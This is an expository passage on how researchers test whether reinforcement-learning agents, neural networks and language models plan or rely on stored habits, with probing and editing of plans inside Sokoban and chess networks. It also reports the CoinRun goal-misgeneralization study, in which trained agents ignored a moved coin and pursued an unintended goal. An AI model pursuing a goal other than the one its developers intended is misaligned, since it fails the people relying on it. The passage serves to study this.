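Some methods pass one kind of revaluation test and fail another. The best-studied example is the successor representation, which stores how often the system can expect to visit each state in the future, starting from the state it is in now. To find out what a state is worth, it multiplies these expected visits by the current rewards. In the notation of *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, slightly simplified, this is

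V(s) = sum over s′ of M(s, s′) × R(s′)

where M(s, s′) is the expected number of visits to s′ after starting from s, with later visits counting for less, and R(s′) is the reward there.

*Reward Bases* derives this from the ordinary definition of value. If r is the list of rewards, T the table of probabilities for moving from one state to the next, and γ the discount, then

V = r + γTr + γ²T²r + … = (I + γT + γ²T² + …)r = Mr

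where I is the table that leaves each state where it is. A planner would keep T and work through the steps when it needs an answer. The successor representation has already added up the steps and keeps only the total, M. This is another case of amortisation.

*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes an experiment in which people first learn two sequences of three pictures, each followed by a reward. If we think of the pictures as rooms, room 1 leads to room 3 and then to room 5, which holds 10 points. Room 2 leads to room 4 and then to room 6, which holds 1 point. With no discount, the successor representation for room 1 records one visit to room 5 and none to room 6, so room 1 is worth 1 × 10 + 0 × 1 = 10 points. The same calculation gives room 2 a value of 1 point.

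Next, the people start from rooms 3 and 4, with either the rewards or the paths swapped. If the rewards are swapped, room 5 holds 1 point and room 6 holds 10. If the paths are swapped, room 3 leads to room 6 and room 4 to room 5. Finally, the people choose between rooms 1 and 2 without having gone through either again. Room 2 is now the right choice in both cases. The table gives the values that three kinds of learner would assign to rooms 1 and 2.

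| Learner | Before the change | Rewards swapped | Paths swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | 10 and 1 | 10 and 1 | 10 and 1 |
| Successor representation | 10 and 1 | 1 and 10 | 10 and 1 |
| Model-based | 10 and 1 | 1 and 10 | 1 and 10 |

The successor representation adapts to the new rewards because it looks them up again each time. It fails when the paths change because its entry for room 1 still records a visit to room 5. It may well have learned that room 3 now leads to room 6, but it has no step that combines this with the fact that room 1 leads to room 3. It would have to go through room 1 again to correct the entry.

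Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, found this pattern in two experiments, where people adapted better to changed rewards than to changed sequences. They describe the successor representation as a "subtler, more cognitive notion of habit". People still adapted somewhat to the changed sequences, so they probably combined the successor representation with some planning.

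A planner that is slow to learn about paths could produce a similar pattern. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* simulates such a planner, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions. In our example, after seeing the new path from each room once, this planner would still give the old path a probability of 0.7. It would value room 1 at 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 7.3 and room 2 at 3.7, and so make the wrong choice. After seeing the new paths twice, it would value the rooms at 5.41 and 5.59 and switch. The successor representation would not switch however often it started from rooms 3 and 4. Varying the amount of experience with the new paths should help separate the two explanations.

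The successor representation also weakens the case that Tolman's rats were planning. A rat that had wandered through an unrewarded maze could have stored which places tend to follow which, then used that knowledge as soon as food appeared. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* models latent learning this way. The detour experiment is harder to explain, because the block changed the paths while the food stayed where it was.

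### Habits that imitate planning

The main objection to the two-step task is that a system can produce the model-based pattern without predicting anything. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, describe a learner that stores just four responses:

- After a win on red, choose A.
- After a win on blue, choose B.
- After no win on red, choose B.
- After no win on blue, choose A.

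If this learner chooses A, lands on blue through a rare transition and wins, it switches to B. It matches the model-based column of the earlier table in every row. It can acquire these responses by model-free learning, because each has tended to lead to reward, without learning that B usually leads to blue. A more elaborate version keeps a running estimate of which screen is better and stores one response for each case.

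Akam and colleagues also found a problem in the usual analysis. They simulated a simplified task, of the kind researchers were developing for animals, in which one screen gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the two occasionally swap. Even an ordinary model-free learner appeared to take the transitions into account. Once it prefers the better option, more of its trials combine a common transition with a win or a rare transition with no win. It repeats its choice after these trials because it already strongly preferred that option, not because of what just happened. The team could correct for this by including in the analysis whether each choice was the better one at the time, but the correction does not detect the learner with four stored responses.

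One remedy is to change the transitions during the experiment. In the version in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*, the common and rare transitions occasionally swap. Once A usually leads to blue, the rule "after a win on blue, choose B" gives the wrong choice. A planner only has to update its record of where A and B lead.

This rules out the four-response habit but not every habit. A learner could store eight responses, four for each arrangement of the transitions, if it could tell which arrangement was in force. That would be especially easy in versions that signal each reversal with a cue, such as the one simulated in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*. The best evidence would come from the first few trials after the first reversal, before the learner has had a chance to practise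 the new arrangement.

Another remedy is to make planning worthwhile. Akam and colleagues calculated that the best model-based learner wins 55.7% of the time on the original task, and the best simple model-free learner 55.8%. On the simplified task, the figures are 64.9% and 59.4%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also found that planning brings no advantage on the original task. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* includes data from a newer version for people that also rewards planning more. Rewarding planning more doesn't rule out clever habits, and may even encourage them, but it makes a negative result more informative, because someone who doesn't plan in the original task may be able to plan but see no reason to.

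The objection is much more serious for animals than for the people Daw and colleagues tested. An animal may do the task for thousands of trials, which gives it plenty of time to learn the four responses. Akam and colleagues accept that there is strong evidence of planning in people who were told in advance how the transitions work.

### Model-based behaviour from model-free training

A system's training method does not determine how it chooses its actions. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues used a model-free method to train a recurrent neural network, whose activity carries information from one trial to the next, on many rounds of a two-step task. They then froze the network's connections, which stopped this training. The network still adapted its choices from trial to trial, and after a win that followed a rare transition,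 it tended to switch its first-step choice, as a model-based learner would.

The network learned in two ways. Slow learning changed its connections and made no predictions about the task. This produced a faster kind of learning, which took place in the network's activity. Calling such a network simply "model-free" would confuse how it was trained with how it behaves.

The choices alone don't prove that the network planned. It had practised a great deal, and its memory of recent trials would have let it keep track of which screen was better and apply a stored response, like the more elaborate habit that Akam and colleagues describe. The experiment does show that model-free training can produce behaviour that adapts in ways the training method does not. To decide between a learned planner and a learned habit, an investigator would need to test the network on changes it had not practised, or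 examine its internal activity.

### Tests on language models

In 2023 Momennejad and another group of colleagues adapted these tests for language models in CogEval, a set of tasks that describe connected rooms and rewards in words. Some tasks changed the rewards or the connections, and others required detours or shortcuts. The eight models, including GPT-4, managed some simple layouts, but they also invented connections and went round in loops. The researchers concluded that planning had not emerged in these models. That was reasonable at the time, but the results are weak evidence about current models, which can solve far longer planning problems, even with every name disguised.

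A rat learns about the lever over many sessions and may have a strong habit by the time the food loses its value. A language model, by contrast, usually gets the rooms, the rewards and the change in a single prompt, so it has had no chance to form a habit for that layout. A wrong answer may therefore come from misreading the text or losing track of the connections. A closer parallel to overtraining would use a task that appeared very often in training, change only the payoff, and check whether the model still gives the familiar answer.

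*Measuring goal-directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of goal-directedness, the extent to which a system's behaviour serves a goal. Roughly, it measures how much better an observer can predict the system's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it acts at random. In squares where only one of the robot's four buttons is best, random choice gives that button a probability of 1/4. If the assumption that the robot is heading for the goal predicts each press with certainty, it improves on chance by log₂(1 ÷ 1/4) = 2 bits per press, the highest possible score.

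The stored move table would get this top score in the original maze, although it predicts nothing. The measure therefore reflects how well a goal accounts for the behaviour, not whether the system is planning. It is more informative about the method when the observer includes situations where the goal has moved, because the move table's score would then fall.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its capabilities. The researchers first test a model on subtasks, such as taking measurements, to estimate how well it could do on the whole task, and then compare that estimate with its actual performance. Suppose a model could score 80 points by using its abilities fully and 20 by choosing carelessly, and it actually scores 50. A simple measure would be (50 − 20) ÷ (80 − 20) = 0.5, meaning the model achieved half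 of the improvement it was capable of. Most of the models in the study were not fully goal-directed.

In every test in this section, a poor result can have two explanations. A model that takes two measurements where twenty would give a better estimate may be unable to work out that more would help, or it may work this out and still not take them. Testing the parts separately makes the first explanation less likely but can't exclude it, because combining several steps is an ability in its own right.

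*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares an agent's actions with the best possible ones, makes controlled changes to its environment, and tests it on tasks with several goals, some of which matter only as steps toward another. It also uses probes, which are small classifiers that read information from the network's internal activity. Combining behavioural tests with probes is useful because an agent can act well by following a stored rule, and it may not use an accurate internal map even if it has one.

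### The coin and the end of the level

All these tests assume that the investigator knows what the system is trying to achieve. An experiment with the video game CoinRun shows how that assumption can fail. The player runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, which in the standard version is always at the far right end of the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on this version and then moved the coin. The agents still handled the obstacles skilfully, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

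Getting the coin and reaching the end of the level had required the same actions in training, so the reward could not train the agents to prefer one goal to the other. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere in a small share of the training levels, the agents became much better at fetching it.

In the original result, the agent behaved the same way after the coin moved, which could reflect either habit or planning. An agent that planned its way to the end of the level would also have ignored the coin, because its goal had not changed. The result is therefore not a failed revaluation test, just as a person who keeps pressing for a snack after a large meal may still want the snack. Moving the coin doesn't establish whether the agent plans, and gives only partial evidence about what goal it would be planning for.

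A different level could test both whether an agent plans and which goal it plans for. Suppose a wall blocks the direct route to the right, the only way round begins with a long detour to the left, and the coin lies in a side passage off that detour. An agent with a stored habit of running right and jumping would get stuck at the wall. An agent that planned to reach the end would take the detour and go past the side passage, while one that planned to get the coin would enter it. These predictions hold only if the agent has not practised similar detours and can see enough of the level to know that the way round exists.

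## Giving the system more time to think

Planning takes many steps, while looking up a stored answer takes about the same time for every problem. An investigator can therefore give a system extra computation before it acts and see whether it does better. The extra computation should help a planner that had too little time, especially on problems with long solutions, but it should not help a system that looks up its answers.

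How much time a planner needs depends on the length of the solution. If the robot in the maze has to act after three rounds of its backward map search, the search has reached only the 10 of 21 possible starting squares that are within three moves of the goal. After six rounds it has reached all 21, and further rounds add nothing. A planner's gains should therefore level off once it has had time to finish. The move table already has an answer for every square, so extra time makes no difference.

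### A network that learned Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until each one is on a target. The player cannot pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and a single mistake can make the level unsolvable. A little extra computation before the first push can therefore help a lot.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, used model-free reinforcement learning to train a network called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) to play Sokoban. They gave it no planner and no separate world model. Their most reliable version has three layers, each with a memory laid out like the game's grid, and runs all three layers three times before every move. The memory carries over from one move to the next, so the network can continue an unfinished computation. This version solved 99% of new levels of the kind it had trained on.

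Guez and colleagues gave the trained network more time by making it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. It saw the same picture at each step, so it received no new information. Its success rate rose by about 5% on medium-difficulty levels, which the researchers had selected because an earlier network failed them ten times in a row. A simpler recurrent network did not improve. Such networks were much worse at Sokoban in general, so the comparison shows only that waiting does not help every network.

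In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained their own copy of DRC and found that six steps of waiting raised its success rate by 4.7%. Beyond 16 steps, the rate fell slightly. Waiting helped most on levels with long solutions, as the test predicts. On levels that the network solved only with extra time, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't wait. On one of these levels, it blocked the path of a second box while pushing the first. After waiting, it moved the boxes in an order that left room for both.

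One result fits less well, which is that the amount of waiting a level needed had little to do with how many positions A* search had to examine to solve it. The network may be searching by different rules, or it may be improving a single plan until it works. Taufeeque and colleagues lean toward the second explanation, with low confidence.

### Pacing before the first push

The trained network also takes extra time when it isn't forced to. In some levels it walks in a loop without touching a box. These loops seem wasteful because every move carries a small penalty.

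Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to move in loops to gain time for planning. They examined 13,702 loops, most of which began in the first five steps of a level, when a mistake can do the most damage. Making the network wait six steps before its first move removed about 75% of the early loops. They also replaced individual loops with the same number of steps spent standing still. In at least 60% of levels, the network's next 30 or more moves then matched the path it would have taken after the loop.

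A loop could also arise by accident, if the network set off on a half-finished plan and then revised it. Waiting would remove such loops too. The researchers therefore trained new versions that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller that penalty was, the more these versions stood still instead of walking in loops, while the total time spent on both stayed about the same. This is good evidence that most of the loops served to gain time, though a few were probably accidental.

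A gain from extra time is weaker evidence about what the network did with that time. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that mechanisms other than planning could produce the same gain. In their DRC network, the gain appeared at about the same stage of training as internal plans, which the next section examines.

### Turning search into stored judgement

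A system needs less time at the moment of acting if it did some of the searching in advance. AlphaZero's training works this way. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a network that looks at a position and returns a probability p for each move and a value v, which estimates the result of the game. The tree search that these numbers guide returns a new set of probabilities, π, based on how often it visited each move. AlphaZero plays against itself using the search, and training then adjusts the network to reduce

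loss = (z − v)² − sum over moves of π log p

where z is the actual result, 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. (A further term keeps the network's parameters small.) The first part improves the network's estimates of who will win. The second makes it propose the moves that the search preferred. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, and the search, having looked at the replies, gives it 70%. Training raises the network's figure toward 70%, so in similar positions it will favour the move before any search begins. The improved network then guides a better search, whose results train the network again.

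This is amortisation, but AlphaZero still searches during games, and its strength grows with thinking time. The stored judgement makes the search much more selective. AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million, and AlphaZero lost none of their 100 games.

### Chess without programmed search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network could play chess using only what it had stored during training. They collected positions from 10 million online games and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, spending 50 milliseconds on each. They trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these 15.3 billion estimates. To play, the network rates every legal move and picks the one with the highest rating. The program has no explicit step for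 considering the opponent's reply.

The network reached an Elo rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. (The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts how they will score against each other.) It also solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles, only 1.3% of which started from a position in its training data. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that memorisation cannot explain its play. That is right if memorisation means looking up whole positions, but the network could still be using more abstract stored patterns, which would put it in the middle of the range between memoriser and planner.

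They also ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero with different amounts of search:

| How the program chooses a move | AlphaZero | Leela Chess Zero |
|---|---|---|
| The network names a move directly | 1777 | 2292 |
| The network's value estimates alone | 1992 | 2418 |
| Search with 400 simulations | 2470 | 2858 |

Ruoss and colleagues' network scored 2299 in the same tournament. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) calls choosing moves by value estimates "depth-one search", so by that definition each row uses more search than the one above it. For Leela, the last step adds 440 points, enough to score about 93% against the version without it. These programs are known to contain a planner, so the table gives an example of how much extra computation can help a system that plans.

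The network that Ruoss and colleagues trained sometimes failed to make progress in winning positions and could end up with a draw. Its training data valued every forced checkmate at 100%, so it could not distinguish a win in three moves from a win in five and might switch back and forth between them. The maze robot would have the same trouble if its stored values recorded only that the goal was reachable. Ruoss and colleagues worked around this by having Stockfish choose when the top five moves all looked winning. The network also made occasional tactical mistakes. According to *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), its play dropped closer to amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. Much of its strength therefore seems to depend on familiar kinds of position.

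Later networks are stronger, but Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid calling any of them a grandmaster in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, because the ratings come from fast online games or games against programs. They further trained a Leela network that had learned to imitate search, using games it played against itself without searching. Its accuracy on checkmates in four moves rose from 77% to 81%, while its playing strength stayed the same or improved slightly. A version trained only on puzzles got even better at them but lost about 260 rating points, so puzzle scores are a poor guide to general strength. Search still helps at the top level. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report in *Chessformer* that Leela beat Stockfish in major computer tournaments after adopting their network design, which it combines with search.

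A network that plays strongly without programmed search may still look ahead internally, because a single pass goes through many layers and each could carry out part of a search. Ruoss and colleagues compared small networks with equal numbers of parameters and found that puzzle accuracy was 55% with two layers, 81% with 16 and no higher with 32. The improvement from two layers to 16 is consistent with layers performing successive steps of look-ahead. But the four-layer network did worst of all, and extra layers also help with tasks that involve no planning, such as recognising images.

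### Language models that reason in writing

A language model makes one pass through its layers for each token it writes, so letting it reason in writing before it answers gives it more computation, much as waiting does for DRC. The written text also stores intermediate results that later passes can use.

This is why a model combined with the text it writes can plan even if a single pass of the model cannot. Suppose one pass can work out only which squares are next to a given square. The model can write down the squares one move from the goal, read that list, write down the squares two moves away, and continue until it reaches the start. The whole process is the same backward search that the maze robot uses, although no single pass finds the route. Anyone judging whether such a system plans should specify whether they mean the model alone or the model with its text.

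Two earlier results fit this account. GPT-5 chose much better moves in unfamiliar chess positions when it reasoned for longer, and GPT-5.6 Sol did much better at the ARC-AGI-3 games when the set-up preserved its reasoning between actions. The second result suggests that the content of the reasoning matters as well as the time spent on it.

However, reasoning does not make up for everything a model lacks. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that, as of April 2026, its authors knew of no language model that had reached competition level at chess by reasoning in words. Ruoss and colleagues' much smaller network had played chess far better using stored judgement.

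To measure the effect of reasoning, an investigator should vary how much a model may write about the same problem. Simply comparing long answers with short ones is misleading, because models tend to write more about harder problems, as GPT-5 did with the scrambled chess positions. Several controls can then separate useful steps from mere length:

- **Replace the working with filler of the same length.** If accuracy holds up, the model needed the extra passes but not the words.
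- **Cut the working short at different points.** If the answer is already settled after the first few lines, the rest contributed little.
- **Change an intermediate result.** If the answer changes to match, the model was using that result.

A recalled routine can pass all of these controls. In long multiplication, each line depends on the ones before it, and a wrong digit leads to a wrong answer, but the person or model doing it never compares possible actions. Gemini's method for Blocksworld is a similar routine. It puts every block on the table and then builds the stacks. This takes more writing when there are more blocks, so a model that used it would also do better with more room to write.

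A more specific control changes a predicted consequence. Suppose a model's working includes the predictions that the left passage is a dead end and the right one leads to the goal, and the investigator swaps them. A model that chooses by comparing these predictions should now go left. If it still goes right, it may be following a routine, or it may have corrected the error by rechecking the maze. The test works best when the model cannot easily check the predictions.

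### Long solutions without choices

A model's failure on long problems can be mistaken for a limit on planning when it has another cause. In *SokoBench*, Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and GPT-oss 120B the simplest possible Sokoban levels. Each was a corridor one square wide, with the player at one end, the target at the other and a box in between. The only sensible plan is to keep walking in the same direction. The models still became less accurate when the solution took more than 25 moves, and they failed completely in the longest corridors.

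Monti and colleagues offer two explanations for this: the models miscount, or they face a fundamental limit on planning ahead. The first is more convincing. Small errors add up, as in the Tower of Hanoi. A model with a 2% chance of miscounting at each square would get a corridor of 25 squares exactly right 60% of the time, and one of 100 squares 13% of the time. When the researchers let the models pass the puzzle to a planning program, results improved only modestly. The program could do all the searching, so the remaining errors probably came from the models describing the corridor wrongly.

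The same caution applies when extra time helps. More time to count would improve a model's results in long corridors, as predicted for a planner, even though a corridor offers no choice of moves. A better test compares problems with equally long solutions but different numbers of plausible wrong moves. If the model uses extra time to compare alternatives, that time should help most on the problems with more wrong moves.

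### What the test can miss

Error correction can also improve accuracy without planning. Suppose a system answers a yes-or-no question from memory and is right 60% of the time, and that its errors are independent. If it answers three times and takes the majority, it will be right 65% of the time, and with nine answers 73%. The extra computation improves its accuracy, but the system never predicts the result of an action.

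A planner, on the other hand, may gain nothing from extra time. On an easy problem, it may finish its plan in the time it already has. It may also have learned to take the time it needs. That could explain why Taufeeque and colleagues saw the benefit of forced waiting on medium-difficulty levels grow at first and later slowly shrink during DRC's training. On hard levels, the benefit held steady.

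Extra time can even make a system perform worse, especially outside its training conditions. Taufeeque and colleagues adapted DRC to larger levels. It solved one level with up to 16 steps of waiting but failed with 32 or more, while another level needed 128 steps. Investigators should therefore try several amounts of extra time before concluding that it doesn't help.

Some systems cannot use extra time. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a network without memory, which processes each picture of the level from scratch, so waiting makes it repeat the same computation. It solved 59% of the medium-difficulty levels, compared with 77% for DRC. Yet the researchers could predict many of its later box moves from its internal activity at the start of a level.

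## Looking for plans inside game-playing networks

If a network's later moves can be predicted from its activity at the start of a level, it may contain a plan, or it may contain information that correlates with those moves but has no effect on them. To find out which, researchers read the information out of the network, watch how it changes as the network computes, and then alter it to see whether the behaviour changes to match.

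### Three conditions for internal planning

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it meets three conditions:

- It forms plans, which are sequences of possible future actions.
- It evaluates these plans by predicting their consequences.
- The plans influence what it does.

Many earlier definitions required a separate component to serve as a world model, but these conditions allow any method of prediction, so a network trained by model-free learning can meet them. They also exclude some systems that contain something like a plan. The stored route in the maze is a sequence of future actions that controls the robot, but the robot never evaluates it.

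Researchers test each condition in turn. They first train probes to read planned actions from the network's activity. They then follow the decoded plan from moment to moment to look for signs that the network drops or improves bad plans. Finally, they change the plan inside the network and check whether the network carries out the new one.

### Reading the plan of a Sokoban network

Bush and colleagues applied this procedure to DRC, the network that solved more Sokoban levels when it had to wait before moving. They trained it for 250 million moves on 8 by 8 boards with four boxes and four targets. Each of its three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board. The researchers guessed that the network would store its plan square by square, and they looked for two pieces of information about each square:

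- whether the player will step onto it later in the level, and from which direction the next time
- whether the player will push a box off it later in the level, and in which direction the next time

The possible answers are up, down, left, right and never. The correct answer depends on what the network does later, so the researchers could record it only after the level ended.

For each possible answer k, the probe calculates a score from the 32 numbers at one square,

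score(k) = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + w₃₂g₃₂

where the g's are the network's activity and the w's are weights that the probe has learned for that answer. It then picks the answer with the highest score. With five answers, the probe has only 5 × 32 = 160 weights, far too few to solve Sokoban by itself. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. Since the player never visits most squares, they used a measure that gives all five answers equal weight, so a probe that always answered "never" would do badly.

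Probes that read the network's activity did far better than baseline probes trained only on the board. Extending the activity probes to include the eight neighbouring squares hardly improved their results, which suggests that the network stores its plan for a square at that square.

The baselines are fairly easy to beat because they use only one or nine squares of the board, which is rarely enough to predict where a box will end up. Beating them shows that the network has computed something about the future that is not visible in those squares, but it does not show that the network uses this information.

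### One board, from first plan to revision

The probes' outputs can be drawn as arrows on the board. The arrows usually form connected paths from boxes to targets, though often with a few mistakes, mostly in the player's route. The network goes through three rounds of computation per move, and Bush and colleagues could see how the arrows changed between rounds.

In one of the hand-made levels, a corridor 14 squares long has a box and a target at its far end and another target on its entrance square. A second box sits beside the entrance target, and the player starts next to that box. Pushing it onto the entrance target, though tempting, permanently blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable.

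After the first three rounds, the plan was for the player to step up into the nearby box and push it onto the entrance target. The network fails if it acts on this plan. The researchers made the network stand still for five steps, and a line of arrows grew backward from the far end of the corridor. When the line reached the entrance, the first part of the plan changed so that the player would push the box to the right, out of the way, and walk in. The network then solved the level.

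Bush and colleagues tested 80 such levels for each of several corridor lengths. To solve at least half of them, the network needed no waiting steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, two when it was 10, and three when it was 14. We would expect this pattern from a search that extends a few squares at a time, and it is better evidence of planning than a general improvement with extra time.

In another level, two parts of the network's plan conflict. For the first three rounds, the arrows lead two boxes to the same target, although one of the boxes cannot reach any other target. By the fifth round, the arrows lead the other box somewhere else. The plan now seems to account for the fact that a box fills the target it lands on.

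These examples are the main evidence that the network evaluates its plans, and they are weaker than the study's other evidence. The researchers designed the levels to make the plans easy to see, and they show only five examples of each kind of revision. Across 1,000 games, the decoded plan predicted the network's later behaviour increasingly well over 15 extra rounds of computation, but this could happen without the network comparing the plan with alternatives.

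When a new wall blocked a planned route partway through a level, the network found another route in all five examples. When a wall disappeared and opened a shorter route, the network switched to it in only three of five. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished and stop searching. A search that stops at the first workable route would behave this way, so the two failures do not count strongly against planning.

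The network also formed plans on boards unlike any in its training. It connected boxes to targets when there were five or six of each, and even when the board had no player, but on some boards without a player the plan later disappeared.

### Steering the network by editing its plan

To test whether the plans guide behaviour, Bush and colleagues built two sets of 200 levels. In one set, the player can walk to the boxes by a short or a long route. In the other, the player can push one of the boxes to its target by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the network takes the short route.

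The researchers tried to make it take the long one by adding a probe's weights to the network's activity at a few squares:

new activity = old activity + weights for the desired answer

They added "never" to squares on the short route and a single direction at the start of the long route. An edit counted as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made edits of similar strength using the weights of untrained, random probes.

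| Layer edited | Player's route | Player's route, random control | Box's route | Box's route, random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edits marked only the start of the long route, and the network filled in the rest. That would be hard to explain if the arrows had no effect on its moves.

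The random edits worked surprisingly often, in about 30% of cases for most layers, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short route can sometimes push the network off it. The evidence for a plan is therefore that the real edits worked much more often than the random ones, except for the box's route in the first layer.

### How the plan grows

A probe can show that a network contains a plan without explaining how the network produces it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism by examining the weights of another DRC network, trained for 2 billion steps on 10 by 10 boards whose outer squares are always walls.

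The network's memory has 96 channels, each holding one number per square. Taufeeque and colleagues found that 59 of them, which they called path channels, store parts of the plan. In a channel for pushing boxes to the right, a high number on a square means the player will push a box right from there. Some path channels mainly cover the next ten moves, and others, the long-term channels, cover moves further ahead. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel holds the later push until the earlier one is over.

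The plan develops as follows:

1. The network puts high values on a few squares next to the boxes, the targets and the player.
2. Small grids of weights, called plan extension kernels, spread these values to neighbouring squares. They extend paths forward from boxes and backward from targets. The kernels for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a path tends to turn only when it cannot continue.
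3. Where a path runs into a wall, the network produces a negative value. The kernels carry it back along the path and erase the last part, which lets another direction take over.
4. Where short-term paths conflict, the channels for different directions suppress each other until the strongest one wins.

The kernels encode which square a box will reach after a push, so they contain part of a world model. Nobody programmed this into the network or trained the network to predict the next position.

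Taufeeque and colleagues tested several parts of this account. When they changed the negative value at a wall to a positive one, the network planned a path straight through the wall. In a larger test on 512 levels, the same change stopped the network from erasing a path in 85% of cases for long-term channels and 49% for short-term channels, where negative values also have other uses. In a level with two equally good paths, both stayed active when the researchers removed the connections through which the directions suppress each other.

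The researchers also wiped the channels' memory of the previous step, so that the network had to recompute their contents from the current board. Doing this to all 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also wiped a random 37 of the path channels, which lowered the share by 41.3%.

Another experiment tried to make the network choose a different next move by editing its plan:

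| What the researchers edited | Success when using channels | Success when using probes |
|---|---|---|
| Plans for boxes | 86.3% | 82.5% |
| Plans for the player | 53.2% | 20.7% |

Edits to the player's plan work less well partly because that plan has no effect while the player is pushing a box. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the difference between channels and probes to the fact that the probes also relied on channels that correlate with the plan but do not help produce the moves. A probe can therefore predict behaviour well and still be misleading about its causes, even in a network that plans.

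The mechanism also helps explain how the network evaluates a plan. Training penalised every move, so shorter routes were better, but the path channels do not record a route's length. The network normally chooses a shorter path because that path connects first. The researchers showed this by giving the network two unfinished paths to the same target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each had two squares missing, the network chose the longer path. When the longer path had three squares missing and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter.

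The Sokoban network predicts where pushes will take the boxes and abandons paths that run into obstacles. This is a crude form of evaluation, but it meets the second condition in a limited sense. The backward search in the maze is similarly crude, since it finds the shortest route by spreading out one square at a time, without adding up and comparing the lengths of complete routes. Abandoning blocked paths does not show that the Sokoban network can compare two workable plans by how good their results would be.

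The main features of the mechanism also appeared in four other networks that started from different random weights. The account does not yet explain what determines when the network leaves one box for another, or why small, apparently irrelevant changes to a level sometimes alter its plan.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Sokoban has one player and a small board, and plans in it are easy to draw. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied a harder case, the network inside Leela Chess Zero. The network was run without its usual search program, so it had to choose each move in a single pass through its 15 layers. It was trained on examples that an earlier version of Leela had produced by searching, so it could have learned to imitate the results of search without searching itself.

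Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500. They dropped any puzzle in which a much smaller network gave more than a 10% probability to any of the player's correct moves, since simple patterns might be enough to solve it. In the puzzles they kept, Leela had to give each of these moves at least 50%, and the opponent's reply had to be easy to predict. In one example, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The researchers count each side's turn as a move, so the "third move" is the player's second turn.

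Leela keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can study what it stores for the square where a piece will land on a later move. The paper gives three lines of evidence that Leela looks ahead.

The first comes from activation patching, which means copying activity from one run of a network into another. For each puzzle, the researchers made a slightly altered position, for example by adding a pawn. They chose changes that made Leela abandon the correct move but hardly affected the smaller network. They then ran Leela on the original position while replacing its activity at one square, in one layer, with activity from the altered position. They measured the effect on the log odds of the correct move,

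log odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

where p is the probability that Leela gives the move. In the tenth layer, replacing the activity at the third move's destination lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Leaving aside the first move's destination and the altered square itself, even the most influential other square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

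The researchers then studied Leela's attention heads, the components that carry information between squares. One head in the twelfth layer often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's destination, where Leela uses it to choose a move. Cutting this one connection, out of about 1.5 million in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Cutting the head's 4,095 other connections together had a much smaller effect. Other heads connect squares according to how a particular piece moves. For example, if the third move was a rook move, the researchers stopped the rook heads from carrying information away from the rook's destination. Such cuts lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested, while cuts to the heads for other pieces had little effect.

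The third line of evidence is a probe that predicted where the third move would land, given the square where the first move lands. It was 92% accurate on puzzles it had not trained on. The same type of probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights, so the probe was not solving the puzzles by itself. This control does not rule out stored patterns, because a network that had learned many common sacrifices could also represent the square where the follow-up usually lands.

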